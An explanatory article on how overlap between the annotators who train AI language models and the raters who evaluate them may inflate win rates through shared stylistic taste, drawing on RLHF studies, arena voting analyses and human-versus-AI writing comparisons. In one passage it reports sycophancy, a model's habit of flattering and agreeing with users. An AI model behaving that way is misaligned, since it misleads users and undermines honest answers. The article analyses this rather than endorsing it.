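# Overlap between the annotators who train AI models and the raters who evaluate them

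## How a model could win by matching its raters' taste

Companies that develop AI language models pay people to judge text at two stages. During training, *annotators* compare several answers that a model has written to the same request, and the developer tunes the model on their choices. After training, *raters* compare the model's answers with those of a rival model, or with the work of a human writer or adviser, to find out which is better. Research papers often use a single word, such as "labeler", for both groups. Each group comes from a *pool*, such as one vendor's contractors or one online platform's participants.

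The annotators who train a model and the raters who evaluate it may be the same people, similar people, or people who follow the same guidelines. The model could then win a comparison partly because training has fitted its writing to the raters' taste, and it might do worse with other readers. How much this happens is an empirical question. A short formula can describe the mechanism, based on how preference training works and how a comparison study turns votes into a score.

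### From comparisons to a tuned model

After its first round of training, a language model is called a base model and can only continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered the same prompt in two short sentences. That further training included preference training, which tunes a model on judgements of which of several responses is better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

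*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Annotators first wrote good answers, and the developers trained the base model to imitate them. Annotators then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a modest number of prompts yields many judgements.

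From these comparisons the developers trained a second model, the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the responses that annotators preferred tend to get the higher numbers. The link between numbers and choices is an old statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, since only the gap matters. Reward scores therefore predict which response these annotators would choose, but have no meaning as absolute grades.

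In the last step, the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human judgements for this step, because the reward model scored the responses in place of annotators.

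Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can work on the comparisons directly, raising the probability of the preferred response in each pair and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model. The method rests on the same assumption about how people choose and aims at the same end state as the version of RLHF above. For both, that end state is

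tuned probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The exponential matters a good deal for questions of taste. Take two answers with the same content, one in bullet points and one in paragraphs, which the starting model produces equally often. Suppose annotators pick the bulleted one 60 times in 100, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, a fully optimised model would write the bulleted version about 58 times as often as the other. Actual training need not get that far, but it can turn a mild lean among annotators into something close to a fixed habit in the model.

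Annotators have plenty of room to follow their own taste. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, observe that developers typically ask annotators which output is better and give them limited instructions. In one of their examples, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. One reply lists possible illnesses, another advises seeing a doctor, and a third is soothing. The annotator's choice depends on whether they put accuracy, referral to experts or reassurance first. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability.

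Hiring more annotators does not remove a bias that they share. Individual quirks that point in different directions cancel out over many comparisons, but a shared bias stays in the average and can pass into the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about one possible source of bias, the strain of annotation work. The effect of this strain on what annotators reward is so far only their hypothesis, but the statistical point holds for any shared preference. They add that checking whether annotators agree with one another, a standard form of quality control, will not remove the problem, because annotators with the same bias will tend to agree.

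Some tuning does not use human annotators. Lambert describes a separate stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as mathematics, where taste matters little. Developers also get many of their comparisons from other AI models, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The argument about overlap applies to the part of a model's behaviour that human comparisons shaped.

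### From votes to a win rate

The usual human evaluation closely resembles the annotators' task. A rater sees two pieces of work on the same assignment and picks the better one. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which compares AI systems that build browser games, follows common practice by randomizing the order of the two games and hiding which system built which until the site has stored the vote. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose its output. For instance, Ouyang and colleagues found that the largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of 85% against GPT-3, give or take three points.

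Studies handle ties differently when calculating win rates, so their figures are only roughly comparable. *3D GameDev Arena* counts a tie as half a win for each side, while other studies drop ties. If 100 comparisons end in 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the first method gives a win rate of 60% and the second gives 62.5%.

When raters compare many models, researchers usually rank the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, the same equation that turns annotators' choices into a reward. Here it assigns each model a single strength. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports these strengths on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes, provided the two answers do not differ in style.

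Hiding the models' names and shuffling the order of their responses protects a study from brand loyalty and from a habit of choosing the response on the left, but raters can still see how each response is written. If they like a certain style and training has taught a model that style, even a perfectly blind study will record the preference.

### Three kinds of overlap

The same people may train a model as annotators and evaluate it as raters. They are then judging a model that their own choices shaped, so even fairly personal preferences can count in its favour.

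Even when the annotators and raters are different people, they may share a vendor, a country, an age group, a level of education, or the experience of reading model output all day for pay. Matching the tastes that come with these shared traits still helps the model, although matching an individual annotator's quirks no longer does.

Annotators and raters may also work from the same instructions. A guideline that tells both groups to reward thoroughness favours a thorough model even if the groups have nothing else in common. The stricter the guideline, the more this matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers, in 2022 work, mostly let their annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. When guidance is that loose, the choice of people matters more than the wording of the instructions.

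These overlaps can occur separately. OpenAI used one team of contractors for both training and evaluating InstructGPT, but had them put helpfulness first in training and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A study can avoid sharing individuals by using held-out raters, who supplied none of the training judgements, but the other two kinds of overlap remain if those raters come from the same vendor and read the same guidelines.

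### The argument as a formula

Suppose raters compare a model's text with a human writer's. The chance that the model wins is

P(model wins) = σ(Δq + w·Δs)

Δq is the quality difference that all raters see, and it is positive when the model's text is better. Δs is how much more the model's text has of some stylistic feature, such as bold type, tidy signposting or a warm tone. The weight w is how much the pool of raters likes that feature, and it is negative if they dislike it.

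Suppose the model's text is somewhat better (Δq = 0.4) and has one unit more of the feature (Δs = 1). Three pools give three different results for this same pair of texts.

| Pool of raters | w | Δq + w·Δs | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the feature, as the annotators do | 0.6 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Indifferent to it | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Dislikes it | −0.6 | −0.2 | 45% |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. In the bottom row, the human writer wins more than half the time, even though those raters see the same quality advantage as the raters in the top row.

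Preference training affects Δs because annotators who like the feature reward it, and the tuned model then uses it more. Human writers have had no such training, so their style differs from the model's. Two models that learned from similar annotators may write in much the same style, in which case Δs is close to zero and the raters' taste hardly matters. Overlap should therefore affect contests between models and people more than contests between two tuned models.

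Training may not always pass the annotators' taste on to the model. Buyl and colleagues compared how annotators and models weigh competing principles. They found that reward models tuned on human preferences came close to the human pattern, but that RLHF may not be enough to carry that pattern over into the language model itself. They studied principles such as avoiding harm, and style may well transfer more easily. If it didn't reach the language model, though, Δs would be small whatever the annotators liked.

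Researchers already fit fuller versions of this formula to real votes. In 2024 the group behind Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, added the length and formatting of answers to its ranking model, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that the ranking changed. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains that this correction is meant to estimate what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. *RSI Arena* applies the same correction and estimates the style weights separately for each of its two rounds of voting, which in effect treats w as a property of the voters.

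*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest recent analysis of this kind, covering some 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its opponent had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Controlling for length and vocabulary as well reduced the figure to 11%. In the formula, these effects correspond to weights of about 0.17 and 0.10, well below the 0.6 in the example. If two answers were otherwise equal, they would raise the win rate of the one with more bold type from 50% to 54% or 53%.

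Several such features can add up, though, and the weight voters gave them varied by topic. The bold-type advantage in odds was 64% for questions about politics and government and 15% for education, with wide margins of error for the smaller topics. Adjusting for everything Zilinskas and colleagues measured moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. They also tested ten combinations of formatting features for joint effects, and none survived correction for multiple testing, which gives some support to simply adding the separate effects. The voters were visitors to a public website, and paid raters may weigh these features differently.

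### What a single win rate leaves open

A win rate from one pool cannot separate Δq from w·Δs, because the votes depend only on the sum of the two. The 73% in the example came from a quality advantage of 0.4 and a style advantage of 0.6. It could also come from a quality advantage of 1.0 with no effect of style, or from slightly worse quality (Δq = −0.2) with a style advantage of 1.2.

Fitting style weights across many comparisons helps up to a point, because answers differ in how much of a feature they contain. But it covers only features that somebody thought to measure, and the meaning of the weights is still disputed. Zilinskas and colleagues say their result could mean that bold type sways voters regardless of content, or that stronger models organise their answers better, in which case removing the effect of style also removes real quality. They checked the rankings against the Epoch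 Capabilities Index, a composite of ability tests that involve no voting. The raw ranking correlated with it at 0.72, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.70, and the fully adjusted ranking at 0.64. The first difference is well within the margin of error, and adjustment also failed to bring the ranking closer to measured capability on most of the other ability tests. They conclude that telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that changes the presentation and leaves the content alone.

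Even that experiment, if run on one pool, would give only that pool's w. The claim about overlap concerns how pools differ, so testing it requires a second pool that reads the same texts. Win rates of 73% in one pool and 45% in the other correspond to log-odds of 1.0 and −0.2. Subtracting the second from the first cancels Δq and leaves 1.2, which is the difference between the two pools' weights multiplied by Δs. This works only if both pools see the same quality difference. Specialists may notice errors that general readers miss, and then the gap between the pools reflects competence as well as taste.

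A taste that every pool shares is also not an effect of overlap, whether or not the taste is a good one. If all readers had w = 0.6, the model would win 73% of comparisons with any set of raters, so replacing the raters would change nothing. Some well-known preferences may be shared this widely. Lambert attributes sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, to human tendencies that often lie outside the criteria a developer would think to give annotators. That habit may well be worth removing, but a different set of raters would not necessarily expose it.

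Overlap can explain only the amount by which a pool's taste for the model's style exceeds that of other readers. Suppose w = 0.6 for the annotators and the raters who resemble them, and w = 0.5 for everyone else. The model then wins 73% of the time with the first group and 71% with the rest. Compared with a reader who is indifferent to style, style adds 13 percentage points to the model's win rate with the first group, and overlap accounts for two of those points.

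## Who annotates the training comparisons, and what they are told

Overlap can affect a win rate only if annotators have tastes of their own and the raters share them. The fullest public account of who annotators are is Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which describes the people OpenAI hired, the test they had to pass and the guidelines they worked from. Researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind published partial accounts the same year. Far less is public about the annotators for the models of 2025 and 2026.

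### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a training-data supplier. Raters from the same team later compared InstructGPT's outputs with GPT-3's and preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. In a preliminary check, raters who had not helped train the model had much the same preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues sent the team a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people answered.

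| Characteristic | Survey answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven other nationalities at about 5% each |
| Age | 18–24: 26%; 25–34: 47%; 35–44: 11%; 45–54: 11%; 55–64: 5%; 65 or over: none |
| Highest education | High school 11%, undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37%, doctorate none |
| Gender | Male 50%, female 44%, nonbinary or other 6% |

The sample is so small that 22% is only four people. More than half of the team did not answer, and their answers might have been different. Later writers have sometimes concluded more from such figures than the data support. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) repeats a second-hand claim that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up half of all OpenAI's crowd workers. That claim appears to come from this survey, where the figure is 44%, or eight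 people on one project.

The respondents in the table were mostly young graduates, few were American and none was over 65, so they were not a cross-section of the people who read English or use chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this. Demographics alone can't show whether a young graduate in Manila or Dhaka likes different prose from a rater in Ohio.

OpenAI also chose its contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model responses by overall quality, and the researchers compared these judgements with their own. Candidates then wrote answers to delicate requests, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech, a question OpenAI asked because it could not legally hire by demographic group. OpenAI used soft cutoffs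 of 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and a grade of 6 for the written answers.

Two people who choose at random agree on about half of all pairs, so a cutoff of 75% removes candidates with very different standards but leaves a fair amount of room for personal taste. The contractors who passed agreed with one another 73% of the time, while an unscreened group from the same vendors reached 77%, so the test doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team. Most of the test concerned sensitive content, and only the ranking exercise touched on what makes one ordinary answer better than another.

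OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons to save money. Where two contractors would have disagreed, the reward model learned from the judgment of whichever one got the task.

### The same people with different priorities

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they compared outputs for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those two. The researchers had not trained the model that way because they would have had to decide when it should refuse a request, a problem they left for later.

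As an exception, the evaluation guidelines let raters favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loan applications. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

This reversal matters when the criteria conflict. Suppose one answer solves the user's problem but contains a false claim, while the other is accurate but less useful. The contractors should prefer the first answer under the training priorities, but usually the second under the evaluation priorities. A model that had only learned what pleased them in training would therefore lose some such comparisons in evaluation. But when both answers to an everyday request are accurate and harmless, the choice depends only on helpfulness, which the same people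 judged in both training and evaluation.

Guidelines may also affect a model's style. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately, listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, and said only at the end that the pumpkin would break. The researchers had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning admitting what one does not know. They suspect that contractors therefore rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same.

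This remains a suspicion, and they call for more study of how different instructions change the data and the model. If they are right, the habit came from the guideline, and any other team following it would have taught the model the same habit. The final evaluation did not always reward hedging. Its guidelines asked raters to prefer answers that did not ramble, and gave "It's not totally clear" as an example of a bad reply to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail, which she never did.

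### Loose guidance at Anthropic, specific rules at DeepMind

Anthropic collected its comparisons from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic invited only workers based in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification. It had tried a general, international group, but spot checks suggested that the group's data was considerably worse. Each worker chatted with a model about any subject and chose between two replies at every turn.

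When Anthropic vetted its workers, about 20 of them had supplied roughly 80% of the data, or 4% each on average, which is enough for one person's habit to be noticeable. Suppose one of these workers always picks the answer in bullet points, while everyone else splits evenly between bullets and paragraphs. Annotators would then choose the bulleted answer in 52% of comparisons. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, with β at 0.1 and full optimisation, the tuned model would write bullets about 2.2 times as often as paragraphs.

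Anthropic chose its regular workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them for agreement with its researchers. It let them work largely from their own intuitions about what was helpful. The researchers later found that their own judgements matched the workers' about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The researchers dropped comparisons in which a worker had only the faintest preference and gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference.

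The researchers told workers to reward only replies that were honest as well as helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, apparently because links make a reply look well sourced. The reward model was then 86% accurate on a separate set of test comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In all three of its confident mistakes, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading reply higher than one that admitted ignorance.

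OpenAI's model hedged too much after the company asked for humility. Anthropic gave its workers more freedom, and its reward model sometimes overrated confident errors. This contrast is consistent with the idea that guidelines and annotators both shape a model's manner, but three test items are weak evidence, and the two projects differed in many other ways.

Anthropic used crowdworkers' votes to rank its models, then added the same votes to the training data. The crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose one reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues write that, with such a setup, people will prefer the tuned model at a predictable rate if the crowdworkers represent them well.

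Even within that pool, the reward model predicted a larger improvement than the workers' votes showed. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this gap to differences between the stored conversations used in training and the ones the workers had.

DeepMind gave much more specific instructions for Sparrow, a chatbot that could back up its answers with evidence from web searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) used 23 rules for the model, including bans on making threats, offering financial advice, and claiming feelings or opinions. Participants first took a tutorial and answered comprehension checks. In one task, they picked the best of several ways to continue a dialogue. In another, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it did.

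DeepMind used these two tasks in a continuous loop, both to produce training data and to score each version of the model. Training and evaluation therefore shared almost entirely the same kind of task and instructions. Participants still disagreed at times about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, but judging a reply against a specific rule depends less on taste than picking the more helpful reply. When a user mentioned weeks of sadness and asked about depression, Sparrow answered that it was not a doctor and that its training ruled out opinions on political, social or religious issues. That reply fits the rules well, but probably few people would prefer it.

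Outsiders can seldom tell who annotated a preference dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, complain that such datasets use small or biased samples from narrow crowdwork or technology communities, include little information about individual annotators, and provide little documentation of the values annotators were to apply. Their dataset links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave them no guidelines on what makes a good response. The sample still skewed White, Western and educated, and all participants spoke English.

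Before chatting with any model, most participants rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their values, which averaged 54. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. Kirk and colleagues say the design of the task may partly explain this weak relationship. If it holds for annotators too, guidelines that list the right priorities will determine only some of their choices.

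### Whose judgement the annotators supply

A guideline can call for the annotator's own opinion or somebody else's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles annotators may have.

Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every response. An annotator who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule them. Under *evidence*, annotators report on something other than the designers' wishes, such as a fact (the correct dose of a medicine) or a community's view (whether a phrase is offensive). Under *authority*, annotators settle a question because of whom they represent, and the developer has reason to follow them even where it disagrees.

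Each role calls for different hiring and checks. A developer that wants annotators to extend its own views should compare their answers with its own and drop those who diverge. One that wants facts should look for expertise. One that wants a community's opinion, or a decision with public authority behind it, needs a representative group and should not treat disagreement as error.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines, answered questions in a shared chat room, tested candidates against their own judgements, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne classes Anthropic's project as evidence, because it relied on the workers' own understanding of "helpful" and "harmful". Coyne also classes Sparrow as evidence, because whether a rule has been broken looks like an objective matter. That classification is debatable,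 since DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules and participants who apply them could just as well be extending the researchers' judgement to new cases.

The roles matter for overlap because they affect whose taste a model learns. If InstructGPT's contractors had extended OpenAI's judgement perfectly, the model would have learned the taste of a few researchers in San Francisco, and the nationalities in the survey would hardly matter. Raters would then favour the model to the extent that they resembled those researchers. With Anthropic's looser guidance, the tastes of about 20 prolific crowdworkers count for more, and the concern would be that raters from Mechanical Turk share those tastes.

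Actual projects mix the roles. OpenAI tested candidates for agreement, but it also asked which groups' sensitivities they understood, which makes sense only if candidates know things the researchers do not. Coyne finds a similar conflict in Anthropic's use of a Slack channel, arguing that discussing hard cases there diluted the workers' independent judgement. However, Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to keep pay fair and hear about problems, which weakens Coyne's example.

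A more serious difficulty is that annotators may not know which role they have. OpenAI's evaluation guidelines asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that a person reading this can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the community, and may not notice that there is a choice. Different annotators will apply different standards, and the reward model then learns from a mixture of them. Coyne suggests this could partly explain why annotators often agree so little, although nobody has yet measured how much the wording contributes.

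Coyne leans towards extension on questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because they have no correct answer and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Annotators may, however, know better than the company what customers like. A developer that follows this advice would choose its model's style deliberately. Raters could still share or dislike that style, but their resemblance to the annotators would no longer be the main thing to check.

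### AI judges, users and experts

Comparisons now come from AI models as well as crowdworkers. In 2026, Coyne still called RLHF the dominant method but described feedback from AI models as a major new trend. AI feedback costs much less than human feedback, and in initial studies it did about as well or better on benchmarks.

Human preferences can still influence models trained with AI feedback in several ways. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early version of the method from Anthropic, in which a language model uses a list of written principles to judge which responses are less harmful. The models trained this way had already gone through RLHF on crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful reply. AI feedback therefore replaced human judgements of harm but not of helpfulness, which probably has more to do with length, tone and layout.

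Developers may also have tuned the AI judge on human preferences. In the earlier example, the annotators pick the bulleted answer 60 times in 100. If a developer replaces nine-tenths of their comparisons with those of an AI judge that has no preference, the bulleted answer wins 51 times in 100, and a fully optimised model writes bullets about 1.5 times as often as paragraphs, instead of 58 times as often. If the judge has learned the annotators' preference and also picks bullets 60 times in 100, the model still writes bullets 58 times as often.

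Coyne points to another influence, the large body of text from which the judge first learned language. When the judge decides whether a reply is "harmful" or "respectful", it draws on how people have used those words, and few of those people were annotators. The designers choose the principles, except in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, where an outside group chooses them. An AI judge's leanings may therefore come from a developer's staff, earlier annotators or the text it learned from, and knowing the share of AI feedback in training is not enough to tell which.

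Users are another source of comparisons. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT offers a user two replies and asks which is better. They presume, without confirmation from OpenAI, that the company trains reward models on the answers. Users know what they wanted because they wrote the request, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to guess the intention behind other people's prompts. Ouyang and colleagues admit that the contractors may have guessed wrong.

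User votes would widen the pool of annotators, but a product's users are also a selected group. Most of the customers whose prompts were used to train InstructGPT came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. A model tuned on its users' votes might also have its greatest advantage on public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, if the same sort of person uses both. Paid raters on a research platform would have less in common with those users. Overlap could plausibly arise this way, but nobody can check without knowing how much weight the votes carry in training.

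There is a good case for hiring experts as annotators. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded links that led nowhere, and Glaese and colleagues found that their participants often lacked the knowledge to tell whether evidence supported a claim. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip tasks outside their expertise. Lodoen and Orchard note a preference for bilingual annotators in translation work, and mention a team that relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts.

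A physician who compares two replies about a drug should catch a wrong dose that a crowdworker would miss. When both doses are right, the physician will probably choose based on clarity, length or tone. Expert annotators would thus decide some comparisons on accuracy that crowdworkers would have decided on taste, but they would decide others on their own professional taste. Physicians who serve as raters in a study might share more of that taste than non-expert raters.

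Developers can also split the judgement into parts with a rubric, a list of criteria that annotators or an AI judge score one at a time. Sparrow's rules worked somewhat like this. Coyne cites research that divides helpfulness into components such as correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and other work in which judging aspects separately gave better results than a single overall verdict. If verbosity has its own score, a preference for long answers shows up there instead of going unnoticed in a vote for "more helpful". But somebody still decides how long is too long and how much the score counts. If an evaluation uses a similar rubric, training and evaluation both depend on that person's decisions, even if the annotators and raters have no contact.

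Outsiders can mostly only guess how much each of these sources contributes to a current model. Coyne's survey appeared in June 2026, but its account of what large developers ask of their annotators still comes from papers published between 2019 and 2022. To assess overlap for a model released this year, an outsider would need to know which vendors and countries supplied the annotators, how much data came from the most prolific of them, and what they were told to reward. They would also need to know what shares of the data came from experts, users and AI judges, and how the developer trained those judges. Lodoen and Orchard point out that ordinary users cannot know who a model's annotators are. Laboratories that treat this data as a competitive advantage have little reason to disclose that information.

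## Who judges the published comparisons of AI and human work

Raters are easier to trace than annotators because researchers who compare AI output with human work usually report where they found their raters, whom they excluded and what they asked. Many of the raters in recent studies of poetry, fiction and emotional support came from Prolific. Kirk and colleagues used the same platform to find the 1,500 people who rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset.

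### Raters from Prolific

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to compare literary passages by AI models with passages by 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used the same 50 target authors and the same three models, so the two studies are not independent evidence. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected scores for short stories planned, written and revised by chains of people, chains of AI agents or mixed chains.

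*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared pairs of replies, one by ChatGPT and one by a person, to people who described a good or bad experience. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which participants rated five poems by known poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5. In a separate experiment, Porter and Machery asked participants to guess whether a person or an AI had written each poem. PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* reports that these 1,634 participants lived in the United States and came from Prolific.

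| Study | Work judged | Raters from Prolific | Country and screening | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary passages of up to 450 words | 516 | Born and living in the US or UK; college degree; 100% acceptance rate on earlier tasks | "Which response is better in terms of writing quality?" |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | Literary passages of 200 to 450 words | 131 | Born in the US or UK; college-educated; 100% acceptance rate | Which passage has the better writing quality |
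| Li and colleagues | Short stories | 227 | Adults living in the US; English as first language | "How is the story's overall creativity?" and the same for "overall quality", on 7-point scales |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Supportive replies | 556 in four experiments | English speakers in Canada and the US; attention checks | Which reply better addressed the experience |
| Porter and Machery, in *Beauty Is Human* | Poems | 696, of whom 230 learned nothing about who wrote each poem | US residents in the separate guessing experiment | How good the poem was, on a 7-point scale |

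The methods sections of the studies on fiction and supportive replies describe no check on whether raters had ever annotated for an AI company. Li and colleagues asked their raters about their background in reading and writing, and could easily have asked about annotation too. A 100% acceptance rate requirement doesn't show whether raters had done such work, since someone with one approved task can meet it as well as someone with hundreds.

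The checks researchers did run targeted careless raters. Li and colleagues kept each story on screen for at least 45 seconds. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison, and ran raters' written explanations through an AI detector to catch any written with a chatbot. These checks make the votes more likely to reflect what raters actually think, but the results still depend on the tastes of the people recruited.

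How closely these raters resemble a model's annotators depends on the developer. Most of the contractors who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey would probably not have met a requirement to be born in the United States or Britain. They were closer to the raters in education, because most had a degree. They were rather young, whereas the raters in the four experiments on supportive replies had average ages ranging from 36 to 42. Anthropic's crowdworkers are a better match by country, because most were American.

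The raters also had less practice than the busiest annotators. Each of Li and colleagues' raters read eight stories in a session of about 20 minutes, while a small group of regular workers supplied most of Anthropic's comparisons. If long exposure to model output changes what people like, it would not have changed most raters' preferences unless they also did annotation work elsewhere.

All these comparisons rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2022. The studies in the table tested later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose annotators may have been quite different. Even Li and colleagues' 2026 study used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo.

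In some of these studies, the human writers resembled the raters more closely than any annotator is known to have. Li and colleagues recruited writers and raters from Prolific with the same country and language requirements. The raters still gave the all-AI stories an average creativity score of 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. In two of their experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues also used human replies from Prolific participants, choosing the five most compassionate of ten writers, and raters still preferred the AI replies.

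Sharing a pool with the readers was therefore not enough for the human writers to win. This is weaker evidence against overlap than it may seem, because people can enjoy prose they cannot write, and these writers had no equivalent of preference training.

Overlap can also favour human work. The 28 writers in the literary studies also served as expert judges, although they never judged their own passages. They shared training, and probably some standards, with the writers whose work they compared with the AI's. Any preference they had for human prose could partly reflect the taste of creative-writing programmes, just as a preference for AI prose could partly reflect annotators' taste.

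### Students, patients and health workers

Other studies recruited their raters elsewhere. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, collected five earlier datasets of human ratings of AI and human fiction. Business students rated one dataset, literature students another, and Mechanical Turk workers a third. Critics and other literary professionals rated the remaining two. The panels were small, with a total of 101 readers for 1,471 stories, and 68 of those readers were the business students.

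Medical studies often use patients or health workers as raters. In a well-known comparison by Ayers and colleagues, healthcare professionals rated ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to questions on a public forum. They chose the chatbot's reply 78.6% of the time, according to the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* lists a study by Kim and colleagues in which 30 laypeople from the Stanford Research Registry were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians'.

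Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. These readers chose to take a quiz about AI, so they may not be typical of the newspaper's audience.

People who did not come from a crowdwork platform can thus also prefer AI text. Having the same individuals in training and evaluation is unlikely to explain the judgments of healthcare professionals or of 86,000 newspaper readers. A taste these groups share with annotators could still contribute, but a taste that widespread would hardly count as overlap between annotators and raters.

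### The raters' question and the annotators' instructions

The annotators for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's 2022 project mostly answered a broad question about which reply was more helpful. Several of the questions in the table are almost as broad. Raters asked about "overall quality", "how good" or "better addressed the experience" have to decide for themselves what matters.

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave a little more guidance, asking readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. A smooth, well-organised text would rate highly on all three, and annotators might well reward it too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that their lay judges mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity, for instance calling a passage easier to follow. An annotator choosing between two correct replies to an everyday request could give the same reasons.

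A broad question also leads people to pick a winner more often than a narrow one does. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked people to chat with two AI models and then compare them on several criteria. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. Many therefore named a winner without seeing any difference in trustworthiness.

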